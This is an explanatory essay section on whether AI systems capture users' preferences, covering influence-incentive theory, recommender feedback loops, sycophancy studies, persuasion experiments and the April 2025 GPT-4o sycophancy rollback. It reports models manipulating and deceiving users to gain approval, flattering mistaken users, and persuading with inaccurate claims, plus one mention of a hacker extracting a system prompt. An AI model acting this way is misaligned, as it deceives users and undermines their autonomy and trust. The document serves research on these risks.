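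In another example, Diana is lying tired on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out, which she scores at -100 while tired and +100 once she has energy. Many people would approve of the nudge, even though the actions, scores and transitions match Bob's exactly. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the mathematical structure alone may not be enough to identify the correct behaviour. Proving that a system has an influence incentive therefore does not prove capture.

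### The general theorem

Bob's case depends on particular numbers, but Theorem 1 in the same paper gives a general condition. The theorem assumes a person with two cognitive states, an original one and a changed one. There are finitely many situations and actions, and each action's outcome is fully predictable. The person enters the changed state only if the system takes a particular action, which it is able to reach, and she can never go back. If the highest long-run average real-time reward a policy can earn is greater after the change than without it, then over a long enough horizon every policy that scores best will change her.

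The proof works because the loss from bringing about the change is limited, while the gain keeps growing. Suppose a news site loses 50 clicks while it shows a reader unfamiliar stories, and each of her visits afterwards brings an extra 0.1 clicks on average. The site recovers the lost clicks after 500 visits, and every later visit adds to its net gain. A smaller gain per visit would only take longer to make up the loss.

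The theorem doesn't apply to Bob, because he recovers as soon as the system leaves him alone, but the arithmetic above shows the incentive in his case directly. Many real tastes also fade without reinforcement. The theorem also doesn't give a general figure for "long enough", and no company will train a system to make a change that takes 40 years of daily visits to become worthwhile. Shortening the horizon can remove some influence incentives, but it leaves others and can introduce new ones.

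Two of the theorem's conditions match parts of the definition of preference capture. The change is irreversible, so it lasts, and it raises the reward, so it suits the objective. None of the conditions concerns whether the person would choose the change on reflection. A maths tutor could therefore satisfy every condition by giving a pupil a lifelong love of the subject that leads the pupil to rate every later lesson more highly.

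### Why counting the original preferences does not help

A natural response is to score everything by what the person wanted at the start. A system that gets no credit for Bob's later enthusiasm seems to have no incentive to produce it. This works when Bob starts in his natural state, and the best policy is then to leave him alone.

Scoring the system by the preferences Bob had when the developer learned them fails if he was already a conspiracy theorist. The best policy is then to keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he stopped believing them anyway, the system would score best by drawing him back in, whatever he now wanted. This is reward lock-in. Carroll and colleagues note that relearning his preferences at regular intervals may not end it, because as long as Bob believes the theories, he will ask for more of them each time.

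Judging outcomes by a person's original preferences can also push the person away from those preferences. The paper adapts an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He has not pursued this ambition, but an AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he lives as a poet, he hates it and scores each step at -10. By his original standard, the best policy is still to make him a poet and keep him one, however miserable he becomes. Optimizing real-time reward works better in this case, because the assistant would leave him alone.

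Carroll and colleagues also imagine a cooperative cooking game in which a robot helps a human player make soup. Each soup needs three onions and one plate, and players come to enjoy whichever they deliver, onions or plates. A completed soup is worth 25 points, and a player who loves onions can get up to 2 more points of enjoyment from it than one who loves plates. A robot that maximizes real-time reward therefore gains by blocking the plates until a plate-lover switches to onions. If its objective is instead her original love of plates, it gains by keeping her away from the onions, in case she tries them and her tastes change.

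### Eight objectives compared

The paper compares eight ways of deciding whose preferences count:

| Objective | How it scores the system | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | By the person's preferences at each step | Rewards making Bob a conspiracy theorist |
| Final reward | By her preferences at the end | Ignores everything she wanted earlier, so influencing Bob pays even over a single step |
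| Initial reward | By her preferences at the start | Locks her in, or pushes her into a life like Derek's |
| Natural shifts reward | By the preferences she would have had without the system | Gives up on helping her improve on that course, and still makes Derek a poet |
| Constrained real-time reward | By her preferences at each step, but allowing only policies that leave their natural course unchanged | Often allows nothing except inaction |
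| Myopic reward | By her preferences now, ignoring all later steps | Still rewards clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | By one set of preferences that the developer considers correct | Requires someone to choose that set, and can still push her away from it |
| ParetoUD | By every set of preferences she could come to have | Often allows nothing except inaction |

ParetoUD is the researchers' own proposal for allowing good influence without first defining what counts as good. A policy qualifies only if the person would consider it at least as good as inaction in every cognitive state she could reach. Among the policies that qualify, the system must choose one for which there is no alternative that she would rate higher in one of those states and lower in none.

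This rule protects both Bob and Derek. It also leaves Diana on the couch, because she objects to the nudge while she is tired. The rule is more useful for Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Staying stuck looks like the worst outcome in every state Taylor could reach, so the rule lets the system encourage either career. But it doesn't choose between them, so an arbitrary tie-break in the software could determine Taylor's career.

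Carroll and colleagues find that all eight objectives either allow undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical. Excessive caution is a different failure from capture. Constrained real-time reward never produces behaviour that the researchers rate as undesirable in their examples. They fault it because in most cases its only acceptable policy is to do nothing. To show that capture is inherent in usable systems, one would therefore have to show that no objective is both useful and safe. Eight failures make that more plausible but do not prove it, because another objective might succeed.

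### Feedback loops without a reward for influence

The arguments so far concern systems that gain by changing people. A system can also change people when its designers assume that their preferences are fixed and give it no way to plan around changes. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025) analyses such a system, a bandit algorithm that recommends an item, observes the response and updates its estimate of what the user likes. In the paper's model, each recommendation draws the user's preferences toward the recommended item, but the algorithm treats all the feedback as evidence about fixed tastes.

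The researchers derived equations for how the algorithm's estimates and the users' preferences change together on average, rather than following every random step. Under certain conditions, the algorithm still learns what the population prefers, despite its false assumption. How the preferences change depends heavily on the balance between exploration (trying items to learn about them) and exploitation (showing whatever currently looks best). Algorithms that exploit more can polarize users.

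A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose Sam's interest in sport is 55% tennis and 45% cricket, and each story he reads moves his interest 1% of the remaining distance toward its subject. An algorithm that always shows the current favourite will show him only tennis, and after 100 stories his interest in tennis will be about 84%. If it shows the two sports equally often, his interest in tennis will be about 52%. The first algorithm does not plan to change Sam's interests, but showing him only tennis makes him click on tennis more reliably.

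Rossi and colleagues (2021), reviewed by Lankireddy and colleagues, found a similar pattern in a model of news readers. Making recommendations less random made the algorithm more effective and opinions more polarized. In a slide presentation, Franklin (2022) describes how recommending a narrow selection makes users more predictable, and notes that the resulting changes often suit the system's owners even when nobody intended them.

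The models assume that people move toward what they are shown, but Sam's interest might fall if he got bored after his twentieth tennis story. The results therefore depend on an assumption that would have to be confirmed with real readers. Click records alone may not be enough to do that. A rising click rate for tennis could mean that the recommender has learned about its users, that they have changed by themselves, or that it has taught them to behave in ways that raise its score. Ashton and Franklin point out that these explanations are hard to tell apart when a recommender keeps learning.

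Carroll and colleagues define an influence incentive in a way that covers some side effects too, because it can apply even when the change itself adds nothing to the score. Much earlier work used the word "incentive" only where a system could gain by controlling the person's preferences. If the algorithm gets no reward for changing Sam, a remedy that removes such rewards would not help him, but more exploration might. Developers can adjust the amount of exploration, so this kind of loop also gives some support to the view that capture results from design choices.

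### Objections and replies

These models don't include a neural network. The best policy for Bob would be the same whether the system used a transformer, the type of network behind current chatbots, or a table listing what to do in each situation. So if capture is "architectural" in Russell's argument, the word can only refer to the learning set-up or the deployment loop. A critic can accept Theorem 1 and still argue that the problem is the choice of objective, which a developer could change.

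The reply depends on how general the system is. In Bob's case the developer has a good choice, because counting his natural preferences leads the system to leave him alone. The poet example calls for a different choice. A narrow product might never have to handle both, but a social media feed or a general assistant handles thousands of situations like Bob's, Derek's and Diana's at once. Carroll and colleagues argue that the developer of such a system would have to rely on one general objective, since nobody can work out the right answer for each situation in advance. On this view, developers can fix any particular case of unwanted influence but have no known way to fix them all at once. This claim is weaker than the claim that every system captures people, and the paper's examples support it better.

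Defenders also answer the complaint that the examples are too simple. The model assumes that the developer knows exactly how the person would judge every action in every cognitive state and how each action would change her, which is far more than real developers know. If none of the eight objectives gives acceptable results in every case even with perfect information, measuring what people want more accurately will not remove the problem.

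A more practical objection is that an incentive may have little effect on what a system does. Theorem 1 describes the best possible policy, and real training may never find it. Freitas-Groff accepts that a sophisticated enough system would change its users as Russell describes, but doubts that current algorithms do. Changing people is hard, and any gain in predictability could be smaller than the random variation in the data, or than the gain from showing people what they already like. He also notes that some apparent changes in preference reflect only new information, as when someone clicks on a channel's later videos because she now knows it exists. The null results from Facebook and Instagram are consistent with his doubt, but they are weak evidence against the theory because the experiments did not measure what people wanted to see.

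Defenders can point to an experiment in which training produced the predicted behaviour in a language model. In his talk *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, Carroll (2024) describes further training a safety-trained model to get a thumbs-up from users. The reward rose and the model began to manipulate and deceive, though he describes the behaviour as very rare. In one of his examples, the model's memory of the user included his drug addiction. The experiment is evidence that a system can come to act on an incentive to manipulate, but it does not show that anyone's preferences changed.

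The argument is harder to apply to chatbots that learn only from paid annotators. Carroll and colleagues interpret ordinary RLHF as similar to final reward, if each fragment of text counts as a step, because the annotator judges an answer after it could have swayed him. But they acknowledge that the incentive is then to influence the annotator. A chatbot might learn to flatter him within one answer and later flatter Maya too, but its training didn't reward it for changing what Maya wants next year. The argument applies much more directly to a product that keeps learning from its own users' ratings or clicks.

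The paper's comparison of existing training methods with its eight objectives also depends on idealized assumptions: the system can infer a person's cognitive state from what it observes, everyone's preferences change by the same rules, and training covers enough situations. Carroll and colleagues argue that real training falls short of these assumptions in ways that probably make matters worse. A reward learned from many people in many moods is an arbitrary mixture of their preferences. Optimizing that mixture can still favour influencing people, and there is no reason to expect it to strike the right balance between what a person wants now and what she will want later.

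Even so, Carroll and colleagues do not conclude that harmful influence is unavoidable. They observe that people usually help one another in acceptable ways without any theory of which version of a friend to serve, and they are cautiously optimistic that AI assistants could do the same. They also warn that companies often have financial reasons to act against their users' interests, which makes acceptable behaviour less likely.

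## The case that capture grows with scale

A system can have an incentive to change people but be too weak to work out how. Freitas-Groff raised this as an objection to Russell's argument, but it gives little reassurance about future systems. According to the scale explanation, the incentive has always existed, and more pre-training makes models better at acting on it. Capture would then grow with each larger model even if developers never changed the reward.

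### Why a larger model might influence people more

Predicting what people write takes some knowledge of people. Someone guessing the next line of a message to an ex-husband will do better if she knows what people in that position tend to feel and do. A larger model usually predicts text better, so it may also be better at predicting how a particular user will react to an answer. Any system whose reward depends on users' reactions could use that ability.

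Better prediction could also let a larger model find a strategy that a smaller one never would. Suppose a news site could gain 2 clicks per 100 stories by leading cookery fans, over several months, toward celebrity scandals. A small model whose forecasts are typically wrong by 10 clicks couldn't distinguish this plan from dozens of useless ones. A larger model with the same reward, but with forecasts typically wrong by only half a click, could identify the plan and would choose it if the reward covered those months. If capture works like this, it could be absent in small models and appear in large ones, so a developer who tested only small models would get no warning.

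*Artificial Influence* (2023), by Matthew Burtell and Thomas Woodside, lists other reasons why AI systems might persuade better than people do. They can write many replies and send the most persuasive one, they never tire, and a health chatbot could adjust its messages to one patient using its experience with all the others. Most of these advantages don't require a large model, since a small one can write 20 drafts with less computation. But a small model may be worse at picking the best draft or changing its approach. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which a 7-billion-parameter model was less able than larger ones to make its language more or less persuasive when instructed.

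However, a larger model is also better at giving people what they already want. If the news site's software can find an excellent cookery story every morning, changing the reader's tastes is worthwhile only if it would get even more clicks. Size helps with both ways of getting clicks, and only experiments can show which it helps more.

### Sycophancy and model size

The first evidence for a trend with model size concerned sycophancy. *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022) reported that larger models were more likely to agree with an opinion the user had stated. Large models did this even before RLHF, which neither added to the behaviour nor removed it. *Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2023) found the same trend in PaLM, a family of models from Google. The behaviour appeared in base models with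 62 billion parameters or more, and further training on instructions increased it. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar et al., 2026) reviews both results.

These findings fit the scale explanation well, because they suggested that pre-training alone makes models more agreeable as they grow. Later results have been less consistent. In 2023 a blogger who writes as nostalgebraist ran one of Perez and colleagues' tests on OpenAI's base models and found little or no sycophancy at any size.

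A larger comparison found the opposite trend. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-Turn Dialogues* (Hong et al., 2025) tested 17 models under repeated pressure from a user and recorded how soon each one gave way and how often it changed its position. According to Yao and colleagues' summary, larger models and models with extra training in reasoning resisted the pressure better. Alignment tuning, the post-training meant to make a model behave as people want, made sycophancy worse.

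Yao and colleagues also tested the effect of size, using multiple-choice questions with correct answers. They compared two Llama-3.1 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and four Qwen2.5 models, with 7 to 72 billion, each before and after post-training. They recorded how strongly a model favoured its own answer, then added a sentence such as "I think the answer is B" and measured how far the odds moved toward B in logits, the unit of log-odds. A movement of 2 logits would reduce odds of 10 to 1 in favour of the right answer to about 1.4 to 1.

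The user's sentence kept its influence as the models grew. It moved the Llama models by 2 to 4 logits at both sizes, and the Qwen base models by 1.4 to 2.8 logits at every size. But the larger models distinguished more between sources. The user's opinion moved the smallest Qwen base model 0.5 logits more than a professor's did, and the largest 0.5 logits less. The post-trained Qwen models with at least 14 billion parameters also gave much less weight to a stranger who was "wrong almost every time", but the 7-billion-parameter model barely discounted that stranger.

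The studies probably disagree partly because they tested different things. Perez and colleagues and Wei and colleagues asked about opinions, which have no correct answer, while Yao and colleagues asked about facts. Hong and colleagues pressured models over many turns, while Yao and colleagues compared model sizes using a single claim in the prompt. One kind of sycophancy may increase with model size while another decreases, so the 2022 and 2023 findings no longer support a general claim that larger models flatter more. Even a clear upward trend would show only that users meet more flattery, not that it changes what they want.

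### Single messages and diminishing returns

Experiments on persuasion address the question more directly because they measure changes in people. In *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024), researchers had 24 language models write 720 messages on 10 American political issues and tested the messages on 25,982 people in a randomized survey experiment. According to *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, the models ranged from one with about 70 million parameters to systems as advanced as GPT-4.

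Larger models wrote more persuasive messages, but the returns diminished sharply. In a logarithmic relationship, going from 1 billion to 10 billion parameters adds as much persuasion as going from 10 billion to 100 billion, although the second step adds ten times as many parameters. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the leading models of the time were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size or smaller.

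They also found that the larger models' advantage seemed to come from writing coherently and staying on topic. Almost every current model can do this, so further growth should do little to make a single message more persuasive. But a model that sends only one message can't learn why the reader disagrees or answer an objection, and larger models might be better at both.

### The *Levers* experiments on conversation

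Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, tested conversations instead, with 76,977 participants, 19 models and 707 political issues. British adults rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked for an average of 9 minutes to a model that the researchers had told to argue for one side, and then rated the statement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation, and the researchers measured a model's effect as the difference between the two groups' final ratings.

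A conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written. For the larger GPT-4.5, the difference was 52%.

To study size, the researchers estimated how much computation went into pre-training each model. They took a group of open models, whose parameters anyone can download, and gave them all the same post-training on 100,000 ordinary conversations. Other models, such as GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok-3, kept their developers' post-training, which differs between companies and is mostly secret. The table lists the main results in points on the 100-point scale.

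| What changed | Average effect on persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times the compute, all models | +1.59 |
| Ten times the compute, models with the same post-training | +1.83 |
| Ten times the compute, developers' own post-training | +0.32 (no reliable trend) |
| Newer version of GPT-4o at the same estimated size | +3.50 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model, open models | +2.32 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model, developers' own post-training | +0.63 |
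| Further training on persuasive conversations, open models | +0.26 (not reliable) |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | +2.29 |
| Giving the model information about the person | +0.43 |

The second row is the best evidence for the scale explanation, because size varied while post-training stayed the same. Its 95% interval runs from 1.42 to 2.25, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance. If a model with this post-training leaves its users at an average of 60 out of 100, one with ten times the compute would leave them at about 62.

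Size was a major factor over the whole range of models in this group. The largest used about 5,000 times as much compute as the smallest, which at 1.83 points per tenfold increase makes a difference of 6.8 points, nearly double the gap between the two versions of GPT-4o. But one more tenfold increase would add less than a good change in post-training. The weakest models may also account for part of the trend, since the smallest had only half a billion parameters and could have struggled to hold a sensible conversation.

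### Why post-training has to stay the same

Among the developers' own models, the estimated gain was 0.32 points per tenfold increase in compute, with an interval from -1.18 to 1.85. The interval includes both zero and the 1.59 points found across all models, so this result alone is not enough to conclude that size doesn't matter. A direct comparison suggests that the trend was weaker among these models than among those with the same post-training, but it does not show why.

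Comparing GPT-4.5 with two versions of GPT-4o shows how post-training can hide the effect of size. Outside estimates put the compute behind GPT-4.5 at about five and a half times that behind GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues found that GPT-4.5 moved people by 10.51 points, compared with 8.62 for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o and 11.76 for the March 2025 version. GPT-4.5 was therefore more persuasive than the older version but less persuasive than the newer one, even though its size advantage over both was the same.

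In a direct test, the two versions of GPT-4o differed by 3.50 points. At 1.59 points per tenfold increase in compute, a developer would need about 160 times the compute to produce that difference through size alone. This comparison assumes, as the researchers did, that OpenAI changed only the post-training between versions, which outsiders can't verify. Developers also keep the sizes of these models secret, and errors in outside estimates tend to make a real trend look flatter.

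Only the *Levers* experiments on open models separate the effect of size from that of post-training, and none of those models was trained with as much compute as GPT-4.5 or Grok-3. Any estimate of how much size alone adds at the frontier is therefore still an extrapolation.

### Reward models, prompts and personal information

Hackenburg and colleagues also tried two ways to make models more persuasive without making them larger. First, they trained a copy of GPT-4o as a reward model, using 56,283 conversations to teach it to predict how persuasive each reply would be. At each turn of a new conversation, the persuading model wrote at least 12 drafts, and the participant received the one with the highest predicted effect. Second, they further trained models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations to teach them to imitate these. Only the first method reliably increased persuasion.

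Choosing replies this way raised the effect of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters from about 6 points to 9, matching the older GPT-4o. In a University of Oxford announcement, Kobi Hackenburg concludes that very small models can become as persuasive as massive proprietary ones. The result counts against the idea that only the largest models can persuade people so well, but a version of GPT-4o, which is much larger, chose the small model's replies. A defender of the scale explanation can answer that the larger model supplied the crucial ability to predict how people will react. A small model that chose its own replies equally well would be a stronger counterexample.

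The researchers also compared eight sets of instructions. A plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.34 points, and an instruction to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them by 10.60, 27% more. Two techniques with a good reputation among human campaigners did worse than the plain instruction: moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's values, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader first draws out the listener's views at length.

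Facts may have persuaded people because the models could supply so many. Each extra checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. When told to use information, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions.

Personal information helped much less, adding 0.43 points on average and no more than 1 point with any method. Depending on the experiment, the model was given the person's initial rating and their reasons for it, or those plus their age, education, politics and other details. The small gain counts against the part of the scale argument that relies on understanding individual users. But a short questionnaire provides far less information about someone than two years of daily conversation, so the result doesn't show how much a chatbot with a long memory could gain.

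### The cost in accuracy

Among models with the same post-training, larger ones made a higher share of accurate claims. If only size varied, people would become both easier to persuade and better informed as models grew. But the methods that increased persuasion without increasing size mostly lowered accuracy. The newer GPT-4o was more persuasive than the older one, but its share of accurate claims was about 13 percentage points lower. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the newer GPT-4o to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The reward model lowered the open models' accuracy by about 2 percentage points.

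The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make up information, it made slightly more false claims but did not become more persuasive. Across all the experiments, false claims had no additional persuasive effect once the researchers took the total number of claims into account. A model that produces many claims quickly may just get more of them wrong.

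Accuracy matters for capture because it affects whether people would approve of the change. Someone who supports a new rail line after reading 20 true claims about it may be glad she changed her mind. If a third of the claims were false, she would probably object once she found out, though correcting them might also undo the change.

### AI against expert human persuaders

Many people expect large models to become dangerous once they can out-persuade the best humans. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they already can. Participants discussed one of 10 British policy questions in a text chat with an AI or a human persuader, without being told which. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

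The AI systems first faced 132 ordinary people from an online recruitment site and beat them by 8.2 points on a 100-point scale. The margin fell to 5.6 points against 87 people who had done best among 1,154 entrants in a persuasion tournament, and to 4.6 points against 56 elite debaters. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the questions, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. In a later experiment, the AI systems beat professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations, by 5.9 points.

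Hackenburg and colleagues then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them, reread their own conversations and see what the AI would have written in their place. The debaters used more facts afterwards but did not become detectably more persuasive, and the AI stayed 4.1 points ahead. The AI normally wrote 294 words per message in under a second, whereas the debaters had written about 54 words in a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

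So the models won largely by delivering more information, not by understanding people better than a champion debater does. The headline result therefore supports the scale explanation less than it first appears to, because a small model can write 300 words just as quickly, although the words may be less relevant. The researchers tested only large commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and did not compare models of different sizes with the same post-training.

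In the *Levers* experiments, the newer GPT-4o moved people by 11.76 points. The later, unrestricted AI systems moved people by an average of 13.9 points in the first two experiments with human opponents. This increase doesn't show that larger models persuade better, because the later systems always had the most effective instructions and argued about questions that debaters had picked as easy to argue.

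In one of the later experiments, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to either an AI or a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the AI increased the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence. A donation is closer to a revealed preference than an opinion on policy is, but it can also reflect a new belief about how much good the money will do. About four and a half months later, the researchers offered participants another £1 and detected no remaining effect from either the AI or the canvassers.

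### How long the persuasion lasts

Preference capture requires a lasting change, and both sets of experiments included follow-ups with participants. In the *Levers* experiments, between 36% and 42% of the original effect remained one month after a conversation with GPT-4o. In the later study, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted 2,782 participants between 5 and 10 months after their conversations. The AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect.

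The two results suggest that the fading slows down. If 60% of what remained disappeared every month, almost nothing would be left after ten months, but about 14% of the AI systems' effect remained. This is only a rough inference, because the studies used different models and questions. Still, a brief conversation can leave a small change in opinion that lasts ten months. Neither follow-up compared models of different sizes, so it is unknown whether larger models produce longer-lasting changes or only larger immediate ones.

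### From persuasion on request to preference capture

In all these experiments, the researchers told the models to persuade people and assigned them a side, so the results measure the models' ability to persuade. The scale explanation holds only if larger models also use that ability without being asked, because doing so raises their reward.

The participants' ratings also mix beliefs with preferences. The importance of checkable claims suggests that the changes were mostly in beliefs, since facts work mainly by changing what people think is true. Shaping someone's tastes over months may require other methods, such as repetition or companionship, and the *Levers* results don't show whether larger models are better at those.

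The direction of the change is another difficulty. Capture has to suit the system's own objective, but the researchers assigned the positions on political issues, and a model gained nothing when a participant came to agree with it. A large model might be good at arguing for nuclear power but have no effective way to make people like celebrity scandals more.

A defender of the scale explanation can reply that the ability to persuade is still necessary for capture, and that many commercial systems already have rewards that depend on their users. If larger models persuade people more easily, they can probably also use persuasion more easily to raise such rewards. This prediction is reasonable, but testing it would require training models of several sizes on the same reward from users and measuring what those users want afterwards.

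### Model size, number of users and length of exposure

"Scale" can also mean the number of people who use an AI system. A larger user base exposes more people but doesn't by itself change the effect on each of them. It could also raise each person's risk if the company trains the model on users' ratings, because more ratings would make it easier to learn what works on people. The cause would then be training on user ratings, not the size of the network.

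Length of exposure is a separate factor because it can change the effect on each individual, as the companion chatbot experiment by Kirk and colleagues suggested. The persuasion experiments mostly measured one conversation of 9 to 14 minutes, whereas many people use chatbots every day.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much repetition could matter. Suppose a person has one conversation a month, each conversation moves her by 10 points, and 40% of her shift remains a month later. Her shift just after each conversation would go from 10 points to 14, then to 15.6, and level off near 16.7. Ten times the compute, which adds 1.59 points, would raise the shift after the first conversation to only 11.6. The calculation assumes that every conversation works as well as the first, but later ones might work less well if people run out of doubts to settle or grow tired of the subject. Hackenburg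 and colleagues list the effect of repeated conversations as a question for future research.

They also point out that, across digital content, the amount of exposure varies far more than how persuasive each exposure is, so exposure can matter more for mass persuasion. Their participants were paid, and few people would otherwise choose to spend 15 minutes debating policy with an AI. Long political arguments with AI may therefore be rare outside experiments, while conversations about work, health and relationships are common.

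Size and exposure are hard to separate because a more capable model is more useful, and people spend more time with useful things. If a company doubled the size of its chatbot and its customers used it twice as much, what they want might change more even if each hour affected them no more than before. This indirect effect matters when deciding whether to release the larger model. But an explanation of capture would attribute it to longer use, and a developer could limit it without shrinking the model, by capping daily use or doing less to keep people using the product.

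## The case that capture comes from design choices

A developer can change many things without changing the network, including a cap on daily use. According to the design explanation, the reward matters most. The cleanest test would train copies of one network on different rewards and compare their effects on users. Several experiments come close, but most measured how the model behaved, not what its users later wanted. The best-known case is a product update that went wrong.

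### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024 and released five major updates over the next year, each with new post-training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that this training combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The weight on each signal shapes how the model behaves.

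OpenAI's April 25, 2025 update to ChatGPT added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its answers. OpenAI also changed how it used memory and fresher data. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI initially believed that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The user ratings had probably made this worse, since users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

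A combined reward can switch to favoring flattery in this way without anyone deciding to reward it. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest correction 1 point above a flattering answer, while user ratings score the flattering answer 2 points above the correction. If the primary signal has 90% of the weight and user ratings have 10%, the correction scores 0.7 points higher overall (0.9 - 0.2). If the split is 60% to 40%, the flattering answer scores 0.2 points higher (0.8 - 0.6). These numbers are invented, and OpenAI's account doesn't give the real weights.

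Memory, which lets ChatGPT use details from earlier conversations, may also have contributed. OpenAI had seen it make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

None of the tests OpenAI required before a launch tracked sycophancy. Its other offline tests looked good, and so did its A/B tests, which compare versions of a model on small groups of users and can act as an outer loop around training. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because the users who tried it seemed to like it. Two days after completing the rollout, the company changed the model's system prompt, the instructions it receives before every conversation. The next day, OpenAI began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours.

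This sequence fits the design explanation well. Sycophancy rose after a round of post-training, and OpenAI reduced it by restoring the earlier version. The company's account mentions no change in network size. But OpenAI changed several things at once, so the episode can't show how much the thumbs-up reward contributed. Fortune (2025) reports another possible cause, the system prompt. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the original prompt, which told the model to match the user's "vibe" and tone, and compared it with the one in use after the rollback. Since OpenAI had rewritten the prompt as an emergency fix, the differences don't show that the original wording caused the problem.

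OpenAI said in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That may not prevent capture, because a person whose wants have changed to suit a product may be satisfied with it for years. In its later account, OpenAI also promised to test for sycophancy before launches and to block a launch over behaviour problems even when A/B tests looked good. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reports that the company later described GPT-5 as less sycophantic and added a warning about overuse to ChatGPT. According to Fortune (2026), GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 let users choose a tone and adjust the chatbot's warmth.

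### How a reward for agreement changes a model

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this kind of training makes a model agree more with users who are mistaken. They start from the base policy, the mix of answers that the model gives before the training in question. Training then tries to earn a high reward without moving too far from that mix. In the ideal case, the probability of each answer y to a prompt x becomes

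new probability of y = (old probability of y) × e^(β × r(x, y)) / Z

Here r(x, y) is the reward for the answer, and β is the strength of optimization, meaning how strongly training favors reward. Z is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a user thinks muscle turns into fat when people stop exercising. Before training, 30% of the model's answers agree with him and 70% correct him. Agreeing earns a reward of 1, correcting earns 0, and β is 1. Training multiplies the weight of the agreeable answers by e, about 2.72, which raises it from 0.30 to 0.82. The corrections keep their weight of 0.70. The share of answers that agree with him therefore rises to about 54% (0.82 out of 1.52).

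If correcting earns 1 and agreeing earns 0, the agreeable answers keep their weight of 0.30 and the corrections go from 0.70 to 1.90. Agreement falls to about 14%. The starting model is the same in both cases, and stronger optimization drives the two outcomes further apart:

| Optimization strength (β) | Agreement if agreeing earns 1 | Agreement if correcting earns 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 30% | 30% |
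| 1 | 54% | 14% |
| 2 | 76% | 5% |
| 3 | 90% | 2% |

The general result concerns a covariance, a measure of whether two quantities tend to be high together. Training raises agreement exactly when, among the base model's answers, agreement has a positive covariance with the factor e^(β × r). When each answer either agrees or doesn't, the change equals

p × (1 - p) × (m₁ - m₀) / Z

where p is the original rate of agreement, and m₁ and m₀ are the average factors for agreeable and correcting answers. In the example, this is 0.30 × 0.70 × 1.72 / 1.52, or about 0.24, which takes agreement from 30% to 54%.

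Because of the term p × (1 - p), the reward's effect also depends on the starting model. If only 1% of that model's answers agreed with the user, the same reward would raise agreement to less than 3%. Training on users' approval is therefore less risky when the model already corrects people reliably.

Real answers also vary in quality, so comparing average rewards is reliable only when optimization is weak. Suppose one correction in 20 is so clear that it earns a reward of 3, while the others still earn 0 and agreeable answers earn 1. Agreement has the higher average reward, and at an optimization strength of 1, it rises from 30% to 37% of answers. At a strength of 2, it falls to 13%, because the exponential factor gives much more weight to the few excellent corrections.

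### Where the reward for agreement comes from

In RLHF, the reward comes from people's comparisons of answers. Only comparisons between an agreeable answer and a correction can create a difference in reward between the two kinds. For each such comparison, Shapira and colleagues convert the chance that the agreeable answer wins into log-odds, then take the average. If the average is positive and the reward model can represent the raters' preferences accurately, it will reward agreement more highly than correction.

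This condition is different from agreeable answers winning most of the time. Suppose nine out of ten agreeable answers each beat a correction 60% of the time, but the tenth is absurd and wins 1% of the time. Agreeable answers win 54% of all comparisons, yet their average log-odds of winning are slightly negative because the absurd answer loses so heavily. The learned reward will then be higher for corrections on average.

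Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, since that person may believe the mistake in it. They did not test this, but with ChatGPT's thumbs-up button, the user who wrote the prompt is also the one who rates the answer.

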